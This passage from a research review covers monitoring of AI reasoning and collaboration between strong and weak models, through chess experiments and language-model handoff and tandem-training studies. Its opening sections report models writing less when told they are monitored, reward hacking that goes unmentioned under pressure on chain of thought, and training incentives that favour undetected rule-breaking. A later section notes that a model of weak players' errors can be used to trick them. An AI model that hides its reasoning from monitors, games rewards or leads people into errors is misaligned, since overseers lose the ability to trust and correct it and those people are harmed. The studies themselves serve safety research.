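The largest change was in how well Astra could control its own reasoning. OpenAI gave models exam questions along with instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. It solved one physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, as instructed. When told to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.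 A model that can control its reasoning on request might also do so to deceive a monitor. Merely telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk of hidden reasoning is mainly in tasks it can do without writing anything down. But that set of tasks is growing. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as before with no written reasoning, measured by how long a person would need.

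OpenAI argues that Astra is better behaved than Sol, which would make the loss of visibility less worrying. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra's actions for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol's 73 times. But monitors generally find less when they watch Astra, so missed cases could account for some of the improvement. Still, when Astra was instructed to sabotage OpenAI's systems, a monitor that saw everything and was tuned to catch as much as possible almost never missed the sabotage.

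### Capability or training?

Training that directly pressures what a model writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which this happened. The quoted passage concerns *reward hacking*, or earning a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend.

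Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

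After Google stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, the model in a similar run mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure was the cause. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so a system doesn't have to be at the frontier to become opaque in this way.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has aimed not to supervise its models' reasoning since it first developed reasoning models. It hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, the first of these models, from users largely to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable. The argument is that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if nobody grades that reasoning. Yet he reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning.

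He gives three reasons. First, reasoning now blends with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, has made models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. The first reason is about how developers train and use models, and the other two are about what models can do.

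Even without a direct incentive, there may be an indirect one. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 10 points and the penalty is 20. Following the rules succeeds 40% of the time, for an average of 4 points. Breaking them always succeeds and is caught one time in five, for an average of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points, so training favours breaking the rules.

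Rewarding an action in training also favours the thoughts that lead to it, such as deciding that a rule was meant for some other situation, even if nobody grades those thoughts. Baum calls this motivated reasoning, and OpenAI considers Astra's euphemisms on the impossible coding tasks consistent with an increase in it. Someone reading such a reasoning trace would find a plausible excuse for the action.

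OpenAI does not know why Astra controls its written reasoning so well. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew during reinforcement learning, and it went together with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the cause was not significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that it was not changes to the model's architecture. The architecture matters because, according to a press report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model runs its internal computation through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This lets the model do more thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has ruled out the architecture, with that confidence, only as the cause of Astra's control over its written reasoning, so the architecture may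 still have helped Astra work without it.

Comparisons between companies suggest that capability is not the only factor in how well a model controls its chain of thought. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and even weaker Gemini models do it better than OpenAI's models. A commenter replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outlier in several ways, but an older model could not be the best at this if only general ability mattered.

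The transfer utility table also allows a rough comparison, because it includes three pairs of models from the same family. In each pair, the more accurate model ranks lower for first-order transfer. GPT-OSS-120B is two places below the smaller model in its family, and Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B are each one place below the smaller models in theirs. Three gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The differences between families are much larger. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranks ten places above GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, ranks seven places below R1 despite being almost as accurate.

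Greater capability seems to affect how easy a model is to follow mostly by making written reasoning unnecessary. A weak model has to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, while a stronger one can skip some and still get the answer. Whether it skips them depends on its training, which may penalize length, reward a consistent language or leave the text unscored. This would explain why the most accurate open model wrote short reasoning traces that small models struggled to continue, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also highly accurate, wrote long ones that they could use. It would also explain why Astra became easier to monitor when it wrote more.

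On this view, developers can recover some of the lost legibility, and Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help. In Jiao and colleagues' tandem version of RLVR, a junior model writes part of each solution, which made the senior model's text slightly more predictable to the junior. Training a model to be checkable can also make it less accurate, an effect called the "legibility tax". This loss could be hard to avoid if, as some studies suggest, part of a stronger model's advantage comes from the few tokens that a weaker model would not have chosen.

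## Can a superhuman chess engine play well with a weak partner?

A stronger system's advantage may come partly from choices that its partner would never have made. If the partner then has to continue from those choices, playing at full strength may be a mistake. Chess is a good place to test this because engines overtook the best human players nearly three decades ago, every game has a clear result, and the website Lichess has published billions of games by players of all levels. Researchers can use these games to build programs that play like weak people, including their mistakes.

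### Two plans

Suppose a senior and a junior share one side of a chess game, and the senior has to choose between two plans. Plan A is a sharp attack that needs exact moves. Plan B gives up the attack for a simpler position with an extra pawn. Their chances of winning depend on who plays the rest of the game:

| Plan | Senior continues | Junior continues | Fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
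| B | 85% | 75% | 80% |

A senior playing alone should choose plan A, but one whose partner may have to take over should usually choose plan B. If the senior keeps control with probability p, plan A wins with probability 0.40 + 0.55p and plan B with probability 0.75 + 0.10p. These are equal when p = 0.35/0.45, so plan A is better only if the senior keeps control more than about 78% of the time.

In this example, the coin is tossed once. Tossing it before every move makes long, exact plans more likely to fail. If an attack needs three precise moves, and the junior finds each of them 30% of the time while the senior always does, the pair gets each move right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. It gets all three right only about 27% of the time.

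Engine evaluations estimate the first column of the table and can be a poor guide to the second. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish rates as level to within a tenth of a pawn. People's results from these positions were not level, even after Park adjusted for the players' ratings. The typical imbalance was only about two percentage points, but positions that favoured White in one group of player accounts tended to favour White in a second group with no accounts in common. The disfavoured side also spent longer thinking. Because players choose their own openings, some of the imbalance may come from who reaches a position rather than how hard it is to play.

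### Tag team and hand and brain

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an engine could learn to choose plans like B. It used two team versions of chess in which each side has a strong senior and a weak junior. The junior is the same on both sides, so any difference in results comes from the seniors.

In *tag team*, a fair coin flip before each move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it. The partners do not confer, and the senior never knows who will move next. West and colleagues later used random handoffs like these to train language models. In *hand and brain*, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and picks a move with a piece of that type.

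The junior was Maia 1100, a neural network that imitates human players rated around 1100 on Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The senior to beat was Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela is far stronger than any person, but its training did not prepare it for a teammate who makes mistakes.

Hamade and colleagues use *skill-compatibility* for the ability to get good results alongside a much weaker partner. They built three seniors to have it.

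The *tree* agent changes how Leela looks ahead. Leela normally searches a tree of possible continuations as if both sides will always play strong moves. The tree agent also accounts for the moves a junior might make, using Maia to predict them.

The *expector* agent looks only a short way ahead, but averages over what may happen. In the tag team, when its own side is next to move, the calculation in simplified form is:

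expected chance of winning = ½ V(s) + ½ Σₘ J(m) V(m)

Here, s is the move the senior would play, J(m) is the probability that the junior plays move m, and V is the estimated chance of winning after a move. A position scores well only if the moves the junior is likely to choose are also good.

The same idea applies in hand and brain. Suppose the best move is a knight move that wins 90% of the time, but the junior would find it only 30% of the time and would otherwise play a knight move that wins 40% of the time. Naming the knight then wins 55% of the time (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40). If the junior would instead choose equally often between two bishop moves that win 70% and 60% of the time, naming the bishop wins 65% of the time. The senior should therefore say "bishop", even though that rules out the best move.

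The *attuned* agent was trained by reinforcement learning on the team games, instead of working out the junior's possible replies in this way. The training rewarded moves that tended to lead to wins when a junior was on the team.

### Better partners, weaker players

The best of the three agents had a win share of 66.5% in the tag team against a side led by Leela, where equal seniors would get 50%. In ordinary chess, a player rated 120 points above the opponent can expect about the same score. The agents also did better than Leela in hand and brain, although the paper's tables give conflicting results for the expector and attuned agents there.

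The same agents lost heavily to Leela at ordinary chess, without juniors, so greater strength can't explain their success in the team games.

Playing much like the weak partner is not enough to make a good senior, even though the resulting positions are familiar to the partner. When Hamade and colleagues put Maia in the senior's place, its side had a win share of just 7.5% against Leela's. The senior has to be strong enough to win the game through its own moves, and give up only as much of that strength as the partner makes necessary.

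In these games, the junior, Maia, received no explanations, had no access to the senior's plans, and did not change how it played. The better seniors chose positions that Maia could handle, so Maia only had to make a reasonable next move. With grandmasters, researchers have instead tried teaching the partner an engine's ideas.

The results compare one mixed pair with another, so they also don't show that the junior was useful. Leela playing every move itself would presumably have beaten all the pairs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied the harder question of whether a mixed team can do better than its stronger member. They paired a version of Maia at the level of a strong club player with a Leela network, and a manager chose between them whenever they disagreed about a move.

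When the two players were about equally strong, almost any sensible manager helped. Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent, counting draws as half, and Leela alone scored 0.35. With Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.48. Letting Stockfish search much deeper raised this to 0.50 at most, although Stockfish playing alone at its deepest setting would have scored 0.94. With a manager that was trained only on game results and did not see the two suggested moves, the team scored 0.54.

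Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute Stockfish's limited success to the same mistake as choosing plan A. Stockfish rated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but weaker players would be playing, and knowing those players turned out to matter more than knowing chess.

That advantage disappeared as the gap between the players grew. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, but by less than Stockfish did as manager. With even stronger versions, neither manager improved on Leela. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game still found moves by Maia, the weaker player, that helped the team, but these moves were few and hard to recognise.

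### Helping and tricking

In the tag team, each side has a weak player, the junior. A senior that can predict a weak player's moves can *help* its own junior by steering towards positions where that junior's likely moves are good. It can also *trick* the opposing junior by steering towards positions where the tempting move is a mistake.

Suppose a quiet move gives the senior's side a 55% chance of winning, whoever replies. A trap gives a 50% chance if the opponents avoid it and 90% if they fall for it. The opposing senior always avoids it, but the opposing junior falls for it 60% of the time. The trap's chance of winning is then 50% if the senior replies and 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% if the junior does. If a fair coin decides who replies, the trap's overall chance is 62%, so it is the better move. Leela would play the quiet move, because it evaluates moves against strong replies.

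Hamade and colleagues separated the effects of tricking and helping from each other and from indirect effects, which arise later in the game rather than in a junior's immediate reply. Tricking raised the win share more than helping did. Pure tricking gave 62.5% and pure helping 57.0%, compared with 50% for an even match.

This affects how far the result applies outside chess. Someone who takes over an AI system's half-finished program has no opponent to trick, so only the smaller gain, from helping the partner, clearly applies. The 66.5% win share in the tag team probably overstates how much a skill-compatible senior could help a partner in such a task.

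It also means the technique is not cooperative in itself. Helping a weak partner avoid mistakes and tricking a weak opponent into them rely on the same model of how weak players go wrong. A system that can keep people away from likely errors could also lead them into those errors.

The Leela project already does the second of these to real people, in games where the engine starts without one of its pieces to make the contest fairer. When an engine that expects perfect replies is a rook down, it has little reason to prefer one move over another, since nearly all of them lose. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the project tuned networks for this situation by having them play against an engine that emulates strong human play. *Some data from leelapieceodds* tentatively identifies that engine as Maia, from the same family of imitators that Hamade and colleagues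 used for their junior.

One of these networks played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where the engine played 31 games without a rook against club players and masters. The engine moved at blitz speed, while its opponents had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its wins came from complicated positions in which its opponents eventually overlooked something, rarely anything obvious. Five people beat it by simplifying the game, and all of them had accuracy scores of at least 97%.

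### Skill and style

Maia 1100 is only one kind of weak player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Maia, examined whether an ordinary engine with a shallower search could stand in for a weak human player. Limiting the search lowered the engine's results to human level but did not make it play the moves that people play. Two players can therefore win equally often but make their mistakes in different positions.

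Hamade and colleagues found that this difference affects a senior's results. They first tried 23 juniors, each imitating a different person. The skill-compatible side had a median win share of 53.3% against Leela's side, and its advantage was statistically significant with 18 of the 23 juniors. This advantage was much smaller than the best one with Maia 1100, and it did not carry over to a weak engine with a different style of play.

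The seniors had therefore adapted to human mistakes, or at least to Maia's version of them, rather than to weakness in general. A senior that has adapted to a partner that misses long diagonal threats gains little from this when its new partner detects every threat two moves deep but plays aimlessly when there are none. Similarly, an AI system that has adapted to a small language model might be a poor partner for a person of similar ability.

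One remedy is to model the particular partner better. Recent models that imitate human players take a player's strength as an input, so a single network can cover beginners and masters. *Chessformer* (2026) trains Maia-3, the latest Maia model, on data from all skill levels in equal proportion, although most games on Lichess are between mid-level players.

Imitating a specific person takes more data. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), the previous best method needed 5,000 to 10,000 of a player's games to predict that player better than a general model did. With 1,000 games, it did worse than the general model. The paper's own method needs far fewer games. But chess players leave unusually complete records of their decisions, and an AI system working with an accountant or a nurse would have much less to learn from.

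### With people in the junior's seat

No people played in the experiments by Hamade and colleagues. The closest later trial is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, where Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) asked which single move an AI should make for a player before the player carries on alone.

Narayanan and colleagues start from the fact that a perfect player's best move always leads to the position from which that player does best. For a human player, the move they would play, the move Stockfish would play and the move that gives them the best chance of winning afterwards may all be different. Narayanan and colleagues trained a network on 256 million positions from human games to estimate which move gives a player the best chance of winning, at any rating from 400 to 2800. In the example of the two plans, the network would choose B, because only the junior's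 column counts.

In simulations from randomly chosen positions, moves picked for the human won slightly more often than Stockfish's, by more than 2 percentage points when the player was rated 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. Detecting gaps of that size with real players could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected 100 positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over both Stockfish's move and a typical human one.

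Twenty chess club members then played 600 games from these positions. Each game began just after one of three moves: Stockfish's, the one picked for the human, or an ordinary human move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move picked for them than after either of the others. At the lowest level, the difference was more than 35 points. The strongest players did no better after the move picked for them than after Stockfish's, although the network had predicted the same 20-point advantage for them. They were apparently better at following up Stockfish's moves than the network had predicted.

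The trial supports the reasoning behind plan B with real people, but in favourable conditions. It used positions where the effect should be large, and the players had no chance to reject the move. Their opponent was a program that imitates people, so some of the extra wins may have come from setting the program problems rather than from making the game easier for the player. The trial did not separate these two effects.

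It also tested only one intervention per game. Narayanan and colleagues simulated more frequent ones, in which the AI took over whenever it expected to gain enough by doing so. For players rated 800, moves chosen to suit the human won more often than Stockfish's as long as the AI made no more than half the moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about one move in twenty. Above these limits, Stockfish's moves won more often. The 78% threshold in the earlier example exists for the same reason, since choosing moves to suit the weaker player makes less sense when the stronger player will play more of the game.

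In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) also tested an arrangement resembling hand and brain. They had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn, an AI system removed the options it rated poorly, and the player chose where to send water from the rest. The system could vary how many options it removed, from none to all but its first choice.

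At the best setting, which left only options that the AI rated close to its top choice, players scored about 30% better than people playing unaided and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The people therefore improved on the AI's play, which Maia probably did not do for Leela. However, the wildfire game is simple, and the AI was not superhuman in the way that a chess engine is. A player choosing between two good places to send water also has fewer ways to ruin the plan than a weak chess player told to move a knight.

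Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied 21 people playing hand and brain with a version of Maia at the level of an average club player. Before every move, the players chose whether to name the piece or make the move, and Maia did the other part. Maia was no stronger than many of the players, so the study doesn't show how people would fare with a superhuman partner. Most players kept the same role from turn to turn, and many said in interviews that they felt more in control of the game when naming the piece, which is the engine's role in the version by Hamade and colleagues.

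## Can language models be trained to work with weaker partners?

A chess senior can help its junior only through the positions it leaves behind, but a language model can also explain itself. Whether this lets a capable model work well with a weaker one without special training depends heavily on the task.

### Untrained pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on small mazes, six cells by six. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed everything. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked. Their main score was:

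weighted outcome = (a − b) / a

Here, a is the length of the shortest path through the maze, and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position the pair reached. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

Almost every model did worse working with an identical copy of itself than working alone with both half-maps. Davidson and colleagues call this loss the collaboration gap. Jiao and colleagues, citing them, use the term *communication tax* for the drop in a model's performance when it has to share the work.

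Some of the losses came from simple misunderstandings. In one maze, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so neither agent had an early sign that anything was wrong.

OpenAI's o3 fell short of its own level when it worked with weaker models, even though it could veto any bad move. With GPT-4.1-mini as its partner, the average score was 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened less carefully, o3 partly copied its style and planned move by move. A single opening message from o3 improved the results of weaker models that then continued without it. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

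Models in larger groups also make poor use of their strongest member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of that member's performance, even when the expert was identified. They compromised between opinions instead of deferring to the expert.

Results on software tasks have been much better. In *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a strong coding model began each task and a weaker one finished it. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, GLM-5.3 alone solved 61.1%, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation, solved 29.2%. When Qwen took over after 30% of the turns that GLM-5.3 had used for the whole task, the pair also solved 61.1%, and the cost of cloud models fell by 82%. Two models stronger than GLM-5.3 had to do more of the work before handing over, 45% for Kimi K3 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a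 loss of about one task in 113 in each case.

The maze and the programming tasks place different demands on the weaker partner. In the maze, each agent has information that the other lacks, both must agree on every move, and an early misunderstanding can ruin the rest of the attempt. In the programming tasks, the senior hands over to the junior only once. The junior receives the senior's files, command history and test results, and can run the program to find out what still fails.

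Inherited work can help a weaker model even if it is still broken. In one task, GLM-5.3 was writing a data compressor. Thirty percent of the way through, its compressed file crashed the decompressor, and Qwen could not finish the job from there. By 45%, GLM-5.3 had traced the fault to a small part of the encoder. The encoder still did not work, but with that diagnosis Qwen could rewrite it successfully.

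Handovers tended to work once a substantial draft existed, testing had produced useful feedback, and the remaining work was mostly local repair or checking. When Li and colleagues asked the senior models to hand over once they noticed these signs, Kimi K3 never did and GLM-5.3 did on only 6 of the 113 tasks. The researchers therefore trained a small separate model to decide when to hand over. In 12 of 22 combinations of models and benchmarks, accuracy rose or fell by less than 5% of its original value.

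### What the junior gets from the senior's work

A second study of programming was less encouraging. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, used two pairs of models on 500 tasks and switched between them at points fixed in advance, whether or not the work was ready. They measured how much of the senior's advantage survived:

share of advantage kept = (pair − junior alone) / (senior alone − junior alone)

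When Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from Claude Opus 4.7, it kept about 50% of the advantage. GPT-5.6 Luna kept 79% when it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares fell to 28% and 53% when the junior received the edited files without a record of how the senior had produced them. So the juniors were using what the senior had written about the work as well as the work itself.

In the opposite direction, when a strong model took over from a weak one, it did better with only the files than with both the files and the full record. Li and colleagues found a similar result. When Qwen did the first 75% of its usual work and GLM-5.3 finished, the pair solved 38.9% of the DeepSWE tasks if GLM-5.3 was given Qwen's whole history directly, and 53.1% if it could consult that history in a separate file. GLM-5.3 would have done better than either by working alone from the start.

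The timing of information also matters. Ganz and colleagues tried tasks in which a user reveals the requirements one by one. The Claude junior kept only 31% of the senior's advantage on these tasks, because nobody could solve the complete problem until after the handover.

A weaker partner has less to work with in mathematics than in a program. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models problems that they had solved at most once in eight attempts. Each model received the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and had to complete the solution. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On the problems chosen for each model separately, success rates reached 35%, but about a fifth of the excerpts already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected the correct answer in an excerpt and reached a wrong one.

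In the earlier experiments on transfer utility, the small models that continued reasoning traces had an easier test because the problems were not chosen to be too hard for them. Li and Goyal's models also did considerably better on programming problems, succeeding roughly 20% to 50% of the time. A junior can test a half-finished program by running it, but can often test a half-finished derivation only by following it.

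### Tandem training

None of these models had practised with a partner. Tandem training, which West and colleagues adapted from the chess experiments, makes the partner part of the training. Each attempt at a problem goes like this:

1. The senior and the junior both read the problem.
2. Each model proposes the next token. The program adds the active model's proposal to a shared text, which both models then read.
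3. Whenever a new word begins, a fair coin flip determines which model is active.
4. When the text is complete, an automatic check of the final answer gives the whole of it a single reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the senior to make successful attempts more likely. The junior is frozen, which means that it never changes.

With a fair coin, a model keeps control for only two words on average. Suppose the pair is solving the lettuce problem and the senior writes "Let p be the". The junior may have to supply the next word. If it has never learned to set up equations, it may write nonsense that leads to a wrong answer. If the senior writes "She spent 14", the junior is more likely to continue sensibly. Over many attempts, the senior's wording shifts towards text that the junior can continue. The senior cannot save the difficult parts for its own turns because it cannot predict when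 those turns will come.

West and colleagues compare this to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one part. Like dropout, the interruptions can stop when training ends. The senior then works alone, and ideally still writes in a way its partner could continue.

A developer who instead rewarded plain language directly would need a measure of plainness, and the senior might learn to exploit its flaws.

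### Dropping the jargon

West and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The senior was a small Llama 2 model trained on the set's own solutions, which repeat every calculation in special brackets. It would write, for example, "14/2 = «14/2=7»7". The junior was a general-purpose version of the same model that did not use these brackets.

The brackets appeared in 99% of the senior's answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still well above the junior's 24%. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the senior in the same way but without a partner, and the brackets stayed in 99% of its answers, so it was the partner that made them disappear.

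The partner was probably not the main reason for the lost accuracy. Training the senior without a partner also reduced its accuracy, from 40% to 34%. West and colleagues used a simple algorithm that discarded failed attempts, so the senior learned mostly from easy problems. In a later version, failed attempts counted against the senior. Its accuracy stayed at around 40%, and the brackets still disappeared.

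The experiment does not fully show how the senior learned to drop them. In the main version, the algorithm reinforced every word of a successful attempt, including the junior's. The senior could therefore have learned partly by copying the junior, without learning anything about what the junior could continue. The later version gave the junior's words only a fifth of the weight of the senior's, which makes copying a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

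The senior also changed its language to suit its partner. When the junior worked in German, French or Serbian, the senior stopped using English within 50 updates, and when the junior worked in Bulgarian, within 80. In pairs that began in two other languages, the senior first switched to English, in which both models did better. But the frozen junior kept returning to its own language, and the senior eventually followed.

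Brackets and languages are fairly easy to give up. A model can delete a bracket without changing its calculation, but a senior that opens with a generating function would have to find a different proof to give up the generating function. These results do not show that tandem training can make a senior do that.

### Tandem training on competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues applied the method to harder problems, with a more modern training algorithm. Their senior was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the junior was a frozen copy of it from before training, so the two began with identical abilities and differed more as the senior improved.

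The training algorithm was GRPO, the common form of RLVR that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. Jiao and colleagues used eight. In simplified form, the senior's loss, which training reduces, was:

loss = −Σ A ln S(yₜ), summed only over the tokens that the senior wrote

A is positive when the joint attempt did better than average and negative when it did worse. S(yₜ) is the probability that the senior gave to the token it wrote. Training on a successful attempt therefore makes the senior's own words more likely. The junior's words affect the reward, but the senior is not directly trained to reproduce them. This removes the copying that complicates the earlier experiment.

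The length of each turn also matters. If the models could switch only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending one. The stronger model does better without interruptions, so the training would gradually revert to ordinary solo training. Jiao and colleagues instead flipped the coin at each new word, since new words are much harder to avoid. They also flipped it after 32 tokens without a new word, because a mathematical formula can run for a long time without a space.

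For the main test, they had the two models alternate after each reasoning step, which is closer to how partners might share real work. The problems came from four collections of competition and university-level mathematics. The main measure was pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. They ran the same tests on a senior trained with ordinary GRPO.

These scores give each senior's handoff robustness:

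handoff robustness = pass@4 with the junior / pass@4 alone

This ratio is 54.74 / 54.85, or 99.8%, for the tandem-trained senior and 52.40 / 55.56, or 94.3%, for the ordinary senior. The communication tax, which is the difference between the two numbers in each ratio, was 0.11 percentage points for the tandem-trained senior and 3.16 for the ordinary one.

| Training | Alone | With the junior | Handoff robustness | Junior's surprise (nats) |
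|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary GRPO, stopped early | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a weak penalty for drifting | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for drifting | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The solo scores have standard errors of about 2 points, so the 0.71-point difference between the ordinary and tandem-trained seniors may be chance. The scores with the junior have standard errors of 2.3 and 2.4 points, about as large as the gap between the two scores. But most of this uncertainty comes from some problems being harder than others, and both seniors worked on the same problems. A paired test, which compares the seniors on each problem, is therefore more informative. In that test, the tandem-trained senior leads by 1.88 points, with a one-sided p-value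 of 0.010.

Jiao and colleagues found similar leads, all statistically significant, when they allowed one, two or eight attempts. These results summarize the same comparison in different ways, so they add less confidence than four separate experiments would. The tests also leave out the largest collection, which supplied 581 of the 1,064 problems, and cannot show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

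The advantage was smaller when a coin flip after each step decided who would write the next one. With eight attempts, the tandem-trained senior's pair led by 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 under strict alternation. That pair led on all four collections.

Handoff robustness can make a handover look better than it is, because it counts problems the junior could have solved alone. Suppose the junior could solve 50% of the problems without help. If it ignored the senior completely, the pair would still retain 91% of a senior's solo score of 54.85%. In Ganz and colleagues' programming results, the GPT pair solved 81.0% of the tasks and the senior alone solved 85.8%, a handoff robustness of 94%. But the junior could solve 63.6% alone, and the pair kept only 79% of the senior's advantage over the junior.

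### Closer to the junior's way of writing

The earlier figures on cross-entropy and overlap also showed that the tandem-trained senior was slightly more predictable to the junior. Jiao and colleagues examined the difference and found that the ordinary senior had come to use more headings, bold labels and horizontal lines, while the tandem-trained senior made more use of phrases that lead from one step to the next, such as "This gives" and "That is". Of the tokens whose frequency ordinary training had changed most, 91% moved back towards the junior's usage under tandem training.

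The junior's surprise dropped mainly at the start of steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works", which a reader can't understand without knowing what L is. The drop was about 0.07 nats for these steps, while the two seniors barely differed on steps that make sense by themselves. This fits the senior's training, in which its partner constantly took over in the middle of a thought.

However, better prediction does not explain all of the improvement in teamwork. Tandem training helped most on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, where the pair's lead reached 6.6 points with eight attempts. Yet the junior's average surprise on those problems was the same for both seniors, at 0.147 nats.

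A more direct way to keep a senior close to its junior is to penalize it for diverging. Developers often add a penalty of this kind to GRPO, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the penalty compared the senior's next-token probabilities with the junior's. It made almost no difference at the usual strength. At 100 times that strength, it made the senior as predictable as the one whose training stopped early, but lowered its solo accuracy by more than 5 points. The junior and this senior then did worse together than the pairs with any other senior in the table, despite a handoff robustness of 98%.

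The penalty applies to every departure from the junior's habits, whether or not it causes trouble. A senior that writes "hence" where the junior would have written "so" is penalized, although the junior can continue from either word. Tandem training penalizes "hence" only if it makes the pair fail more often. The senior can therefore keep the departures that help it solve problems and that the junior can handle.

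Stopping ordinary training early also gave a more predictable senior, but a less capable one. Tandem training avoided most of this trade-off, but two models had to run at every step, so reaching the chosen version of the senior took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8.

### Did the junior follow the work?

A successful handoff doesn't show that the junior followed the senior's work. As mentioned earlier, the junior may have corrected errors or solved parts of the problem on its own. Jiao and colleagues note that the two models may also have divided the labour.

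Li and Goyal's experiments show that a model can be good at working around a partner's text but bad at building on it. In one test, they interrupted correct reasoning with a passage about a different problem and checked whether the model could return to the original one. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time on problems that all the models could normally solve. But when it was given a stronger model's correct reasoning to build on, it solved only 6.1% of the hard problems. A weaker model like this could do well in a handoff test mainly because it is good at ignoring its partner.

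Ability alone did not predict recovery either. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at math on its own among the 15 models Li and Goyal tested, recovered only 33.4% of the time. When they gave two small models further reinforcement learning without a partner, the models' recovery improved much more than their ability to use guidance.

A better test of following would give the junior problems it cannot solve alone and compare how it does with the senior's real steps, with no steps, and with steps that contain an error. If the junior is following the work, the real steps should help and the flawed steps should hurt unless it catches the error. AgentBaton comes closer to this test than tandem training does, because Qwen could solve only 29.2% of the programming tasks alone and more than twice as many when GLM-5.3 started them. But even in AgentBaton, the junior could learn a lot by running the code, without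 following the senior's reasoning.

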